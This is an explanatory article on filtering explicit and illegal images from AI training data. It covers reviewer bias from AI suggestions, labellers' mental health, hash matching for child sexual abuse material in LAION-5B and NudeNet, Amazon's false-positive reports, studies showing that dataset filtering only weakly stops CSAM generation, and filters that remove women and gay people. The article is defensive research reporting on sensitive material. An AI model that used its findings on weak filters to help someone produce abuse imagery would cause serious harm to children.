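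Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, measured how much AI suggestions change people's labels. In their study, 410 people tagged quotations from community discussions with themes such as vaccine hesitancy. When annotators worked unaided, the majority's labels overlapped with GPT-4's by only 40%. When other annotators saw GPT-4's suggestions first, the overlap rose to between 81% and 87%. These annotators worked no faster, although an extra question about the suggestions may have slowed them down.

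Showing reviewers a classifier's suggestions is a serious problem if their labels are then used to test the classifier. GPT-4 had an F1 score of 0.47 when judged by unaided labels and 0.79 when judged by the labels of people who had seen its suggestions, although its answers were the same. Suggestions can also inflate agreement between annotators. All five annotators of a quotation agreed with GPT-4's labels 8% of the time when unaided, and 38% of the time when the interface highlighted its choices in advance.

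The design of the task also affects what reviewers decide. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 people to check figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from companies' emissions tables. People who had to correct each figure they rejected accepted more wrong figures. Bonuses for accuracy had no consistent effect. People who were sceptical of AI caught more errors.

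Neither experiment involved explicit images, and mistakes may be more obvious in those than in a table of emissions or a list of themes. But borderline nudity is a matter of judgment, like Schroeder and colleagues' themes. A developer can reduce the risk by hiding the score from reviewers and mixing unflagged images into the queue, so that an image's presence there doesn't reveal that it was flagged.

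### The harm to reviewers

The Kenyan worker who asked about the story was one of about three dozen employees of Sama, an outsourcing company, who labelled descriptions of sexual abuse, violence and hate speech for OpenAI from late 2021. OpenAI used the labels for a tool that detected toxic content in ChatGPT, and said the work also helped it remove such content from training data.

Perrigo found that the workers took home between about $1.32 and $2 an hour. Three of them said they had to label 150 to 250 passages in a nine-hour shift, which leaves two to four minutes per passage, and a passage could exceed 1,000 words. Sama disputed both figures, putting pay at $1.46 to $3.74 an hour and the workload at 70 passages a shift. All four workers Perrigo interviewed described lasting mental scars, and one had recurring visions of a scene he had read. They called the counselling rare and unhelpful,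 while Sama said licensed therapists were available at any time.

In February 2022 Sama also began collecting sexual and violent images for OpenAI. A billing document listed some of the first 1,400 images as child sexual abuse material. OpenAI said it had never wanted that material and had not opened it. Sama then cancelled all its work for OpenAI, eight months early. The cancellation spared the workers further exposure, but some lost their jobs. Most moved to lower-paid projects without the monthly bonus of about $70 for explicit content.

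Surveys suggest that distress is common in this kind of work. Spence and DeMarco surveyed 160 of the roughly 200 moderators at an international company in the entertainment industry. About 24% had moderate to severe psychological distress, and a third had scores associated with clinical depression. Moderators who saw distressing content every day scored 4 to 5 points higher on a 40-point distress scale than those who saw it less often. The high response rate makes this better evidence than earlier anonymous surveys, which distressed people may have been more likely to answer. But the study has no comparison group and leaves out people who had already quit. It also covers platform moderators, whose work may differ from labelling training data.

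The evidence for common protections is weaker. Moderators who used the company's wellbeing services had fewer symptoms of secondary trauma, but not significantly less distress. In *Evaluating image modification as a harm reduction approach in content moderation*, Lewitzka, Liebeknecht and colleagues (2026) tested blurring images and removing their colour, two options Facebook offers its moderators. They assigned 309 people to view 32 images, most of them disturbing, in one of these formats or unaltered. Neither change reduced anxiety, low mood or unwanted memories of the images. In a second experiment, 365 people chose their own format, and anxiety rose no less among those who chose blurred or colourless images. Most participants were not moderators and each saw the images only once, so the results are weak evidence of how these formats affect moderators over months of exposure.

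Workers' pay and protection are still in dispute. *'AI Is African Intelligence'* (Koebler, 2026) describes Kenyan workers who remain underpaid for AI training and moderation and are organising through the Data Labelers Association. In November, *Meta Faces Fresh Pressure Over Content Moderators' Mental Health* (Ngugi, 2026) covered moderators in Nairobi who say their work for Meta damaged their health.

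### Which jobs justify the cost

Platforms are now letting AI make more of the decisions on individual items. According to PYMNTS's *Meta Phases Out Human Moderators as AI Detection Outpaces Teams*, Meta found in trials that its newer systems caught twice as much adult sexual solicitation. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* for the first half of 2026 credits language models with reducing nudity on Facebook. It also puts Meta's enforcement precision on Facebook at about 91%, which means roughly one removal in eleven is a mistake. Meta plans to keep a specialised team of its own staff.

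How much explicit material reviewers of a training corpus see depends greatly on their job. Someone who reviewed images in the hypothetical review band for eight hours, at ten seconds each, would see 2,880 images, about 300 of them explicit. Someone who checked 10,000 images that had passed the filter at a threshold of 0.1 would see about four explicit ones.

A better definition of sexually explicit content, or a few hundred labels on images that are hard to classify, can change the classifier's scores for millions of similar images. A reviewer's decision on an image in the review band affects only that image, unless the developer also uses the decision to retrain the classifier, as Meta does.

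## Illegal images and removal after release

A developer can tolerate some misses when filtering out legal pornography, but not when filtering out child sexual abuse material (CSAM). Each photograph records a crime against a real child, and every further copy prolongs the harm, regardless of what a model learns from it. Possessing CSAM is also a crime, and a developer whose filter catches 98% of it still possesses the other 2%.

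An NSFW score doesn't indicate the age of the people in an image, and most developers can't use the normal methods to improve a filter for child sexual abuse material. They can't collect examples to train a classifier, label a sample to measure its recall, or send doubtful images to ordinary reviewers. In *Exposing the Rotten Reality of AI Training Data* (Hendrix, 2023), David Thiel, then chief technologist at the Stanford Internet Observatory, explains that people who work with a dataset can't legally search it for this material and must report any they come across.

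### Matching known images

Hash matching finds known images by comparing their digital fingerprints, or hashes, so nobody has to open the images. NCMEC's analysts review an image or video at least three times before adding its hash to the list they share with companies, according to the organization's *2025 CyberTipline Report*. By the end of 2025, 78 companies had access to more than 12.1 million hashes.

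A cryptographic hash depends on every byte of the file. Identical copies have the same hash, but resizing a picture or saving it again usually changes the hash completely. A perceptual hash, such as Microsoft's PhotoDNA, depends on what the picture looks like, so a slightly altered copy has a similar hash. The software measures the distance between two hashes and reports a match if it is within a set limit. A higher limit catches more altered copies but also flags more unrelated pictures.

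The method catches many images because the same ones circulate for years. Companies sent NCMEC 29.4 million images in 2025, of which 13.9 million were unique. Images of one child have appeared in submissions more than 1.4 million times over 20 years.

Hash matching can't catch an image that nobody has identified yet. Detecting such an image takes a classifier trained to recognise abuse, which few organisations can build. Thorn offers one alongside its hash matching. Its classifier can only flag an image as probably abusive, so somebody with permission to view it has to confirm the result.

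### What Stanford found in LAION-5B

LAION had used CLIP and a list of keywords to remove illegal images from LAION-5B. Thiel told Hendrix that some of the keywords were legal terms, which are of little use with a model trained on pictures. He thought LAION could have removed every known abuse image if it had consulted a child-protection organisation while building the dataset.

Thiel began examining LAION-5B in about September 2023, after someone outside Stanford reported suspicious content and said nobody had acted on it. The dataset contains links, captions and scores rather than image files, so Thiel's team could send the links to PhotoDNA's online service, which fetched the images and compared their hashes with those of known material. This meant the researchers didn't have to download or view the images. The Canadian Centre for Child Protection, a charity whose staff are allowed to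 view such images, checked the matches. NCMEC supplied cryptographic hashes, and the team used Thorn's classifier to look for previously unidentified images.

In *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models*, Thiel (2023) reported many hundreds of known abuse images and new ones that outside organisations confirmed. Gizmodo gives the number of suspected images as 3,226. The most widely cited figure is 1,008, the number of working links that led to confirmed or likely abuse images.

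That is about one link in 5.8 million. A reviewer who checked 10,000 random images from the dataset would have had about a 0.2% chance of finding an illegal image. A clean sample of that size is useful evidence about pornography, but almost none about material this rare.

The true number was probably higher, because about 30% of the links the team checked no longer worked. Anyone who had downloaded the dataset earlier might have the missing images. Thiel estimated that the total was perhaps 30 to 50% higher, though his gut feeling was that it could be two to five times what the team had found.

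LAION withdrew the dataset on 19 December 2023, the day before the report came out. LAION (2023) stated that European data protection law required such material to be deleted immediately. It later complained that it had heard about the findings from Bloomberg rather than Stanford, and only a day before publication.

### How LAION cleaned the dataset

If LAION had simply deleted the links and published a new version, anyone could have compared it with the old one to find the links to abuse images. Thiel told Hendrix that he had at first hoped to find and remove the links, but came to think that the dataset needed much larger changes.

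LAION released a cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, on 30 August 2024. It checked the dataset against 14 million hashes from the Canadian Centre, 3,114 from Thiel and 2.2 million from the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds abuse images online and has them taken down (LAION, 2024). LAION had computed hashes of the dataset's images in 2023 so that users could detect whether somebody had replaced the picture behind a link. It could therefore compare the two sets of hashes without opening any links.

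The comparison produced 2,236 matches, including Stanford's 1,008. LAION thinks most of the other matched links no longer work. It removed all the matches along with other links that it selected by NSFW score and caption keywords, about 65 million in total, so comparing the two versions of the dataset no longer exposes the illegal links. A stricter version also excludes images that score above 0.45 on LAION's NSFW detector, which brings the total removed to 176 million, or 3% of the original dataset.

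LAION's upper limit of 2,236 applies only to files whose exact hashes were on the lists, although LAION says it refutes much higher estimates. LAION's own figures suggest that such lists miss a lot. The two charities' 16.2 million hashes produced at most 1,147 matches, while Thiel's 3,114 produced 1,714. At least 1,089 of the matches, almost half, therefore came only from the Stanford investigation, probably because Thiel's team had also used perceptual hashes and a classifier, which can find altered copies and new images. Some of those matches may not be illegal, since LAION didn't open the links.

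LAION concluded that automated filters alone were not reliable enough and advised anyone building a dataset from the web to get hash lists from child-protection organisations. Human Rights Watch had reported links to legal pictures that might contain private information about children, and LAION also removed those links.

### Copies and models that remain

Removing a link from LAION-5B doesn't take the image off the web or delete it from the computers of people who downloaded it. Thiel told 404 Media that anyone with the full dataset had CSAM "unless you took some extraordinary measures to stop it". LAION urged users to delete or clean their copies. Users can clean a copy safely by discarding everything missing from Re-LAION-5B, as Aubin and colleagues did for MONET. But nobody can make every user delete or clean their copy. IT World Canada reports that no central authority hosts the images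 in an open dataset like LAION-5B.

Cleaning a dataset doesn't change models already trained on it. According to Fortune (2023), Stanford wanted websites to stop offering an older version of Stable Diffusion, particularly in forms that lacked safeguards and were often used to make abusive images. The model remained easily available for another eight months. ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say* reports that the company Runway removed it from Hugging Face the same week LAION released the cleaned dataset. By then users had made many modified versions, probably thousands by Thiel's 2023 estimate, and removing the original doesn't remove those.

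Illegal images have also turned up in NudeNet, a dataset for training nudity detectors that contains more than 700,000 images from social media, image hosts and pornography sites. In October 2025 the Canadian Centre for Child Protection's *Child sexual abuse and exploitation images identified in dataset* reported that nearly 680 of the images were known or suspected to show abuse or other harmful treatment of children. More than 120 showed identified or known victims.

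That is about one image in a thousand, a far higher share than in LAION-5B. One likely reason is that the makers of a nudity detector need many explicit examples, so they collect images from places where abuse material is more common. The Canadian Centre looked only for images it already knew about, so it may have missed others.

The dataset had been available on the website Academic Torrents since June 2019. The site stopped offering the images after the Canadian Centre sent a removal notice, but that doesn't affect copies people downloaded over those six years. The Canadian Centre found more than 250 academic works that cited the dataset, used it or used a classifier trained on it. Of the 50 it examined, 13 had used the dataset and 29 had relied on the classifier. Researchers could run the classifier without having the images, but it had been trained on a collection that contained illegal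 material.

### Amazon's false positives

US companies must report suspected CSAM to NCMEC once they become aware of it. In 2025 Amazon sent NCMEC about 1.1 million reports of images and videos that it had found in data from the public web and removed before training its models. According to a Bloomberg investigation, published in The Star as *Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material* (2026), there were so many reports because Amazon had compared the data with hashes of known abuse material using what a spokesperson called "an over-inclusive threshold" to avoid missing anything.

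Amazon later had people review the matches. They confirmed 4,376 as CSAM and found that the other 1,093,671, or 99.6%, were false positives. Amazon retracted those reports.

Amazon scanned billions of items and wrongly flagged only a tiny share of the harmless ones. If it scanned two billion, its false positive rate was about 0.05%. But only about one item in 457,000 was confirmed abuse material, so almost every match was false.

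The loose threshold was reasonable for cleaning training data. Amazon discarded about 250 harmless items for every abuse image, and a developer with billions of items can spare a million. But Amazon also reported everything it removed, which left NCMEC and the police to deal with the harmless items.

NCMEC told Stanford researcher Riana Pfefferkorn that those reports included neither the file nor its hash, according to her *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics*. They also gave no location or suspect. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Releases New and Disturbing Information on Online Child Exploitation* reports that police couldn't act on any of them. False positives can also lead investigators to waste time on false leads, the Washington Times (2026) notes. The 4,376 genuine cases were mixed in with the false ones, and without web addresses NCMEC couldn't ask anyone to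 take the images down.

The reports also misled the public. NCMEC's form had a single box marked "Generative AI", which companies ticked for anything from AI-generated abuse images to real photographs in training data. Amazon sent 380,000 of the 485,000 such reports NCMEC received in the first half of 2025, and none of Amazon's concerned AI-generated material. According to Pfefferkorn, the press took the total as evidence of a flood of AI-generated images, and a press release for a Senate bill repeated the claim. NCMEC told her that it had learned about the false positives only a week before the Bloomberg story appeared in January 2026.

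Google and OpenAI also told Bloomberg that they had found possible CSAM in training data and reported it. An NCMEC official said that companies other than Amazon had made "a handful" of reports, but those companies made more than 12,000 training-data reports according to figures NCMEC gave the Senate in March 2026.

Amazon has since changed its process. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley’s Big Tech Investigation Yields Child Safety Results*, people now confirm each match from the public web before Amazon reports it, and the reports include the file and the address it came from. A developer can therefore use a loose setting to remove images and still send NCMEC only confirmed cases.

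### Removing every image of a child

Removing CSAM from the data may not be enough, because a model can combine what it learns from ordinary pictures of children and from adult pornography. Black Forest Labs therefore removes the pornography too. In *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation*, Creţu, Kireev and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of removing pictures of children instead, partly because "child" is easier to define than "sexually explicit conduct". They counted anyone under 18 as a child, including people in drawings and in pictures that showed only part of a body.

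Researchers compared more than 20 automatic methods for finding children in images, using the image, the caption or both. The best method found 94% of the pictures of children in a test set of about 10,000 images of people, but wrongly flagged 35% of the images without children. When the researchers applied it to a dataset of 2.3 million images, it removed 27% of them. They estimated that only about 7% of the images in the dataset showed children, so roughly three quarters of the removed images did not. At least 9,800 pictures of children remained, and millions would remain in a dataset of billions of images.

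Creţu and colleagues couldn't legally or ethically test whether the filtered models could produce CSAM, so they tested for images of a child wearing glasses instead. Like CSAM, these images combine two things that a model can learn separately. The researchers trained image generators from scratch on filtered and unfiltered versions of two datasets, keeping the other settings the same, and asked people to judge the results.

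The filter made the target picture harder to generate, and the children in the pictures looked at least six years older. But users of a closed model, who can only send it prompts, would need at most about ten extra attempts. Creţu explains in *Dataset Filtering Provides Only Limited Protection Against CSAM Generation in Text-to-Image Models* (Koltermann, 2026) that the filter doesn't make the task "hard enough to stop a determined user".

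When the researchers modified their filtered models, as users of open models can, almost all of the protection disappeared. A better detector might not solve this problem. To imitate a perfect filter, the researchers tested an existing model on a cartoon character created after the model was trained. The original model couldn't draw the character, but a modified version could.

A child wearing glasses is a much simpler subject than CSAM, and the test pictures all showed faces and clothed people. The illegal combination of children and sexual content might be harder or easier for a model to produce. The generators were small by commercial standards, although Creţu and colleagues expect filtering to be less effective with larger datasets, since more pictures of children would slip through. They tested the filter on its own, whereas a closed model usually has other safeguards. Their experiment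 provides little evidence about how well it works to remove pornography but keep pictures of children, as Black Forest Labs does.

Removing pictures of children from the training data also changed how the models depicted other things. Models trained on either dataset produced older-looking women for the prompt "mother". Models trained on the dataset of pictures containing faces more often produced images that looked like paintings or other artwork for "mother" and "woman", and less often produced a recognisable playground for "playground". The team suspects that the filter had removed most of the playground pictures in that dataset because they had children in them.

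Creţu and colleagues then tried more precise filters, which removed fewer pictures by mistake but missed slightly more children. With the face dataset, mothers no longer looked significantly older and women no longer looked more like artwork. But with the other dataset, the new filter made playgrounds harder to generate and made mothers look more like artwork, which the original filter had not done.

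## Which people disappear from filtered data

Creţu and colleagues removed pictures of children on purpose. NSFW filters also often remove a larger share of material about women than about men, and of material about gay people than about straight people, although they aren't designed to.

### Two causes with the same result

A group loses more data than others if more of the material about it is explicit, or if the classifier wrongly flags more of the harmless material about it. For any group, the share of images that a filter removes is

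share removed = (e × r) + (1 − e) × f

Here e is the share of the group's images that are explicit, r is the filter's recall on those images, and f is its false positive rate on the group's harmless images.

Suppose a filter removes 3.7% of the pictures of women and 1.9% of the pictures of men. For men, 1% of the pictures are explicit, and the classifier has a recall of 90% and a false positive rate of 1%. The filter could remove more pictures of women because 3% of them are explicit, even if the classifier has the same recall and false positive rate for both groups. It could also remove more because the classifier is biased, with the same recall and the same share of explicit pictures but a false positive rate of 2.8% for women.

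A developer can tell these cases apart by checking the removed pictures, but not from the totals alone. About 74% of the removed pictures of women are explicit if the content differs, compared with only about 25% if the classifier is biased. A developer can also run the classifier on pictures that people have already judged harmless. None of these pictures are explicit, so e is zero, and any difference in removal rates between groups is a difference in false positives.

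### Harmless photographs of women

Leu and colleagues ran three classifiers on harmless pictures from two collections, one gathered loosely from the web and one of everyday scenes. To compare women with men, they used only pictures in which everyone appeared to be the same gender. These are the shares that each classifier wrongly flagged:

| Classifier | Women, web pictures | Men, web pictures | Women, everyday scenes | Men, everyday scenes |
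|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAION's detector | 18.5% | 0.7% | 5.1% | 0.8% |
| Stable Diffusion safety checker | 5.5% | 4.1% | 1.2% | 1.2% |
| Five-category network | 1.2% | 0.2% | 0.8% | 0.2% |

At a threshold of 0.7, LAION's detector flagged nearly one in five of the web pictures of women, 28 times the rate for men. Most of the flagged women were doing ordinary things such as playing sports, eating or posing for the camera. The detector flagged few men, many of whom had features that people associate with femininity.

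The Stable Diffusion checker also starts from CLIP embeddings, but it treated women and men almost alike, so CLIP alone probably doesn't explain the gap. A likelier source is the examples LAION used to train its detector. If most of the pornographic examples showed women and most of the neutral ones didn't, the detector could have learned to treat a woman's face as a sign of pornography. That would fit the finding that faces affected its scores more than anything else.

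Some of the gap may still reflect what the pictures show. Leu and colleagues suspected that the web collection contained more pictures resembling NSFW material, and a harmless picture can be suggestive. If a larger share of the women than of the men in that collection wore swimwear, even a classifier that ignored gender would flag women more often. This may partly explain why the gap was much smaller for everyday scenes.

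If a collection has 100 harmless pictures of women and 100 of men, and LAION's detector flags them at the rates for web pictures, about 81 pictures of women and 99 of men would remain. Women's share would fall from 50% to about 45%, but only to 49% at the rates for everyday scenes. The threshold of 0.1 that Stability AI used for Stable Diffusion 2.0 would flag at least as many pictures of each gender as a threshold of 0.7 does, though the gap between women and men could be wider or narrower.

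Women were already a minority of the people pictured in LAION-400M, one of the largest public collections. In *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025) used software to label about 200 million people in the dataset's pictures. It classed 42% as men and 35% as women, and the rest were unclear or in mixed groups. If LAION's detector removed people at the rates for web pictures, women's share of those classed as men or women would fall from about 45% to 41%.

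The proportion of women in training pictures seems to affect how often a model draws women. Girrbach and colleagues took thousands of words for occupations and social roles, and compared how often women appeared in the training pictures captioned with each word and in the pictures Stable Diffusion made for it. The share of women in the training pictures predicted about 64% of the variation in their share of the generated pictures. The researchers didn't retrain the model on altered data, so this is a correlation, but it suggests that removing pictures of women that have a particular caption can change whom a model draws for that caption.

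### Age, skin tone and a bra

Leu and colleagues also compared age groups in the web collection. LAION's detector wrongly flagged 12.3% of pictures of people aged about 15 to 29, compared with 3.5% for older adults up to 64, 1.2% for children and none for people over 64. The other two classifiers flagged children most often, and the Stable Diffusion checker flagged 9.1% of their pictures. Many of the flagged children were babies wearing only a nappy or nothing.

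All three classifiers flagged people with lighter skin more often than people with darker skin. In the web pictures, LAION's detector flagged 8.4% of lighter-skinned people and 1.9% of darker-skinned people. Leu and colleagues urge caution because they had about eight times as many pictures of lighter-skinned people. But the smaller group contained 1,048 pictures, so chance is unlikely to explain a gap that wide. The study also didn't separate skin tone or age from gender, and a group with more women would have a higher rate for that reason alone.

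Small sample sizes are a bigger problem for the age results. The collection had only 223 pictures of people over 64, so the true rate at which LAION's detector flags them could be as high as about 1.3%. Leu and colleagues did not measure how many explicit images were missed, partly because collecting such images raises ethical problems. A classifier that generally gives women higher scores may flag more harmless pictures of them but also miss fewer explicit ones.

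Commercial tools have shown similar patterns. The Pulitzer Center's *‘There Is No Standard’* (2023) describes an investigation by two Guardian journalists, who ran hundreds of photos through tools from Google, Microsoft and Amazon. Microsoft's tool scored a picture of two women in underwear 96% for "raciness" and a comparable picture of two men 14%. All three gave a US National Cancer Institute picture of a breast examination high scores for sexual content or nudity.

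One of the journalists, Gianluca Mauro, tested Microsoft's tool on himself. Bare-chested in long trousers, he scored below 22%. The score rose to 97% when he put on a bra, which covered more of his skin, and was 99% when the bra was next to him instead. The journalists chose their own photos, so their results don't show how often the tools make such mistakes, but the bra test is more informative because so little changed between the pictures. Microsoft replied that its initial results didn't suggest a disproportionate number of false positives for women.

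### The missing women in DALL·E 2's data

After OpenAI filtered DALL·E 2's training data, the word "woman" appeared 14% less often in captions and "man" 6% less often. These figures don't show how many of the removed pictures were explicit. They also include the effect of a violence filter, which may have removed a different mix of men and women than the sexual content filter did.

OpenAI noticed the problem when it compared its two GLIDE models. For the prompt "a ceo", the model trained on unfiltered images drew more men than women, while the one trained on filtered images drew almost only men. The change in word counts seems too small to explain this, since losing 14% of women and 6% of men would turn an even split into one with 48% women. The filter may have removed more women from some kinds of picture than from others, or the model may have exaggerated a small imbalance. The company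 offered the prompt as an example and gave no counts, so it may be an extreme case.

OpenAI offset the shift by reweighting the remaining images. It took equal numbers of images from the filtered and unfiltered datasets and trained a classifier to guess which dataset each had come from. It then gave each image x in the filtered dataset the weight

w(x) = P(unfiltered | x) / P(filtered | x)

If the classifier puts the chance that an image came from the unfiltered dataset at 0.8, the chance that it came from the filtered dataset is 0.2, and the image's weight is 0.8 / 0.2 = 4. Images like this one make up four times as large a share of the unfiltered data as of the filtered data, so each one that remains after filtering counts four times.

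In the example where women's share fell from 50% to 45%, each picture of a woman would get a weight of 50/45, or about 1.11, and each picture of a man 50/55, or about 0.91. Each group would then contribute half of the training again.

Reweighting only works if the classifier is fairly crude. A classifier that could recognise exactly what the filter removes would give every surviving image the same probability of coming from the filtered dataset, so all the weights would be the same and reweighting would change nothing. OpenAI therefore used a simple classifier that could detect broad categories but could not reliably predict whether the filter would remove a particular image.

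After reweighting, the frequencies of "woman" and "man" were each within about 1% of their original values. OpenAI also trained the filtered model further with the new weights, and it then behaved much more like the unfiltered model on the examples of bias OpenAI had found. Reweighting was meant to undo the filter's effect, and it did not correct the imbalance in the original data. The unfiltered model had also drawn mostly male chief executives.

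If a filter removed every photograph of breastfeeding, weights couldn't compensate, because there would be none left to count more heavily. If it left one in a hundred, a large weight would make the model train more on photographs of the same few mothers without showing it any others. Very large weights might also encourage copying, since OpenAI found in separate tests that models sometimes copy images with many near-duplicates in the training data.

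A later filter can widen the gap again. After the NSFW filter, DataComp's process keeps only the 30% of pictures that best match their captions, according to CLIP. In *Who's in and who's out?*, Hong, Kohno and colleagues (2024) studied this step. Among pictures with a single detected face, software classed 42% more as male than as female before the step, and 64% more afterwards. Captions with words such as "lesbian" and "transgender" were also less likely to be kept than captions that mentioned other groups. Hong and colleagues caution that the captions may differ in quality. They also didn't examine the earlier NSFW filter, which may have caused some of the initial gap.

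### Pages about gay people

The best-known evidence on text comes from C4, whose makers removed every page containing any word from a blocklist. The list, originally meant to keep rude words out of a search engine's suggestions, included "sex" as well as slurs and swear words. For *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021), Dodge, Sap and colleagues rebuilt the corpus without the blocklist to find out what it had removed.

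The blocklist removed about 8% of the pages but 21% of the text, because longer pages are more likely to contain a listed word. Dodge and colleagues sorted 100,000 of the removed pages into 50 clusters by vocabulary. Only 16 clusters, containing 31% of the sampled pages, were largely sexual. Others concerned medicine, science, law or politics.

Pages that mentioned a sexual orientation were more likely to be removed than pages that mentioned a race or ethnicity. Dodge and colleagues read a small random sample of the removed pages that mentioned "lesbian" or "gay", and judged 22% of the "lesbian" pages and 36% of the "gay" pages neither offensive nor sexual. Several of these were about same-sex marriage or dating. The blocklist therefore removed some harmless pages about gay people, but most of the sampled pages were judged offensive or sexual, and a perfect classifier might have removed many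 of those too.

The differences between dialects were larger. The blocklist removed 42% of pages in African American English and 32% of pages in what the study calls Hispanic-aligned English, but only 6.2% of pages in White-aligned English. Software trained on tweets assigned each page to a dialect by its vocabulary. It may have classified some pornography or abuse as African American English because of the slang it contained, which would exaggerate the gap.

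C4 dates from 2019, and many developers now use classifiers instead of word lists or alongside them. But more recent comparisons include C4's blocklist, and it still affects people's representation more than most of the alternatives do.

### Named men and women

Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025), in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, collected 55 technical reports on language models and related datasets to find out how developers filter harmful text. They found no mention of such filtering in the reports for ten of the models they list, including GPT-4 and Claude. They then applied seven published filters to five samples of about 100,000 web pages each.

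To find out which people the filters affected, Stranisci and Hardmeier identified people named in the text and looked up their gender and origin in Wikidata, a public database. They compared Western people with a group they call post-colonial, which includes some minorities in Western countries, such as African Americans. The table shows the share of mentions that each filter removed.

| Filter | Western women | Post-colonial women | Western men | Post-colonial men |
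|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4's blocklist | 4.2% | 3.0% | 2.3% | 1.6% |
| List of hateful terms (Hatebase) | 0.5% | 0.9% | 0.4% | 0.6% |
| Perspective | 0.13% | 0.11% | 0.11% | 0.11% |
| Dolma's fastText classifier | 0.9% | 0.7% | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| profanity-check (a toxicity classifier) | 0.89% | 0.52% | 0.21% | 0.22% |
| Quality filter based on Wikipedia | 12.7% | 11.2% | 15.1% | 17.2% |
| Quality filter based on pages linked from Reddit | 33.1% | 33.4% | 44.6% | 42.6% |

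C4's blocklist and the fastText classifier removed mentions of women at higher rates than mentions of men, but had little effect on the overall balance. Women made up 21.5% of the mentions before filtering. C4's blocklist would lower that share to about 21.2%, while the quality filter based on Reddit links would raise it to about 24.7% because it removed a larger share of the mentions of men. Measuring how filtering changes the representation of women therefore requires examining quality filters too, although they aren't meant to target sexual content.

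The method covers only people with an entry in Wikidata, who are mostly Western men. Filters might remove pages about unnamed women, or about women in general, at a different rate.

The study also gives direct evidence that the content differs. The men removed by the filters for harmful text had roughly the same occupations as men in the whole sample. Among the Western women removed, the most common occupation was pornographic actor, which wasn't in the top five for Western women overall. Models were also unusually common among the post-colonial women removed. These women were probably more likely to appear in sexual text, though a sentence about a performer's court case can contain a listed word without being explicit.

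### The 2026 audit's flag rates

In their June 2026 audit, Stranisci and colleagues extended the comparison to sentences that mention a gender, a country or a named person. C4's blocklist flagged 61.4% of the sentences about women and 47.3% of those about men. It flagged 76.8% of the sentences about transgender people and 48.5% of those about cisgender people (people who aren't transgender). It also flagged 99.3% of the sentences about Central America, 82.2% of those about Eastern Asia and 46.4% of those about Western Europe.

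Stranisci and colleagues calculated these figures only on sentences that at least one of their four filters had flagged, so the figures are not removal rates. The 99.3% for Central America means that the blocklist flagged nearly all the sentences about the region that any filter flagged. Those sentences could be half of everything written about the region or one sentence in a thousand.

A blocklist can account for a high share of the flagged sentences about a group while removing few of the sentences about that group. Suppose a corpus has 1,000 sentences about each of two groups. The filters flag ten sentences about the first group, all through the blocklist, and 100 about the second, 50 of them through the blocklist. The blocklist accounts for 100% of the flagged sentences about the first group and 50% of those about the second, but it removes only 1% of all sentences about the first group,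 compared with 5% for the second.

The figures suggest that filters flag text about different groups for different reasons. Dolma's classifier flagged only 8.1% of the same sentences about Central America. It also flagged a slightly smaller share of the sentences about transgender people (20.5%) than of those about cisgender people (23.0%). The blocklist consists largely of sexual words, so much of the text it flagged about Central Americans and transgender people probably contains sexual vocabulary.

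Vocabulary alone doesn't show whether a sentence is pornographic. Three guardrail models, which take the whole sentence into account, flagged between 66% and 99% of the sentences about Central America, and flagged sentences about transgender people more often than those about cisgender people. More of this text may be sexual, for instance because pornographic sites use nationalities as search tags, or the guardrails may share the blocklist's bias. The students who reviewed part of the data would have kept 88.5% of what the filters flagged, but separating the two explanations would require that figure for each group.

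### How much of the difference is content

Other evidence supports the view that the web sexualises some groups more than others. *Aesthetics as Structural Harm* (2026) cites a Bloomberg finding that 20% of the captions for "Latina" in Stable Diffusion's training data included explicit terms. *SoUnD Framework* (2023) reports that many of the topics most associated with terms for sexual identities in LAION-400M were sexual. The top topic for "heterosexuality" was "LGBT Porn". Filtering out sexual content could remove nearly half of the instances of some identity terms.

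Filters remove material about some groups both by mistake and because it contains sexual or offensive content, and the balance between these causes varies by group. LAION's detector clearly makes more mistakes on pictures of women, since the test pictures were harmless and any it flagged were mistakes. For text about gay people in C4, Dodge and colleagues' sample suggests that sexual or offensive content accounted for most of the removals and mistakes for about a quarter to a third. The published rates aren't enough to estimate the balance for transgender people or Central Americans.

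### Erasure or protection

Critics argue that these filters make already marginalised groups less visible. Stranisci and colleagues call this "epistemic erasure", because the model cannot learn from what a filter removes. Dodge and colleagues recommend against using blocklists at all when building a corpus from the web.

The case for filtering is that the material it removes harms the same groups that disappear from the data. Birhane (2021), in *Multimodal datasets*, found pictures and captions of rape, pornography and racist slurs in LAION-400M, along with demeaning stereotypes. *SoUnD Framework* adds that sex workers often did not agree to have such material published. Keeping this material would raise the number of women or gay people in a dataset, but largely by adding pictures that sexualise them. Leu and colleagues, who documented the errors on women, still consider automatic filters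 necessary.

Transgender people have reason to object both to sexualized images of them and to the filters meant to block such images. In *Stereotypes and Smut*, Ungless, Ross and Lauscher (2023) had people label 984 pictures from three image generators. About 12% of the pictures for prompts that mentioned trans people contained actual or implied nudity, significantly more than for prompts such as "a woman" or "a man". Stable Diffusion's safety checker also blacked out a picture for "Transgender man at a corporate event", and DALL·E 2 refused some prompts about a smiling transgender person stroking a dog, perhaps because of the word "stroking".

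Ungless and colleagues then surveyed non-cisgender people who knew something about AI. Most rejected simple rules for limiting offensive content and asked instead for carefully chosen training data, a say for the community and the ability to customise a model. The respondents came from social media and a group for queer AI researchers, so they may not be typical. Still, their answers suggest that developers can do more than adjust the amount of filtering, since a corpus can contain little pornography about transgender people and plenty of other material about them.

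Counting the harmless pages a filter removes separately from the explicit ones would settle part of the dispute. Few people on either side would defend removing a page about same-sex marriage because it contains the word "sex". They could still disagree about a perfect filter that removed only pornography, if very few pages about lesbians remained. The model would then have little text from which to learn about lesbians.

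### What a developer can change

Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethics researcher at Hugging Face, told the Guardian that companies should check whether their algorithms perform similarly on women, men and other groups. For a training filter, that means measuring false positives separately for each group, as Leu and colleagues did. A developer would need about 9,500 pictures of each group, all labelled harmless, to estimate a false positive rate of 1% to within a fifth of its true value.

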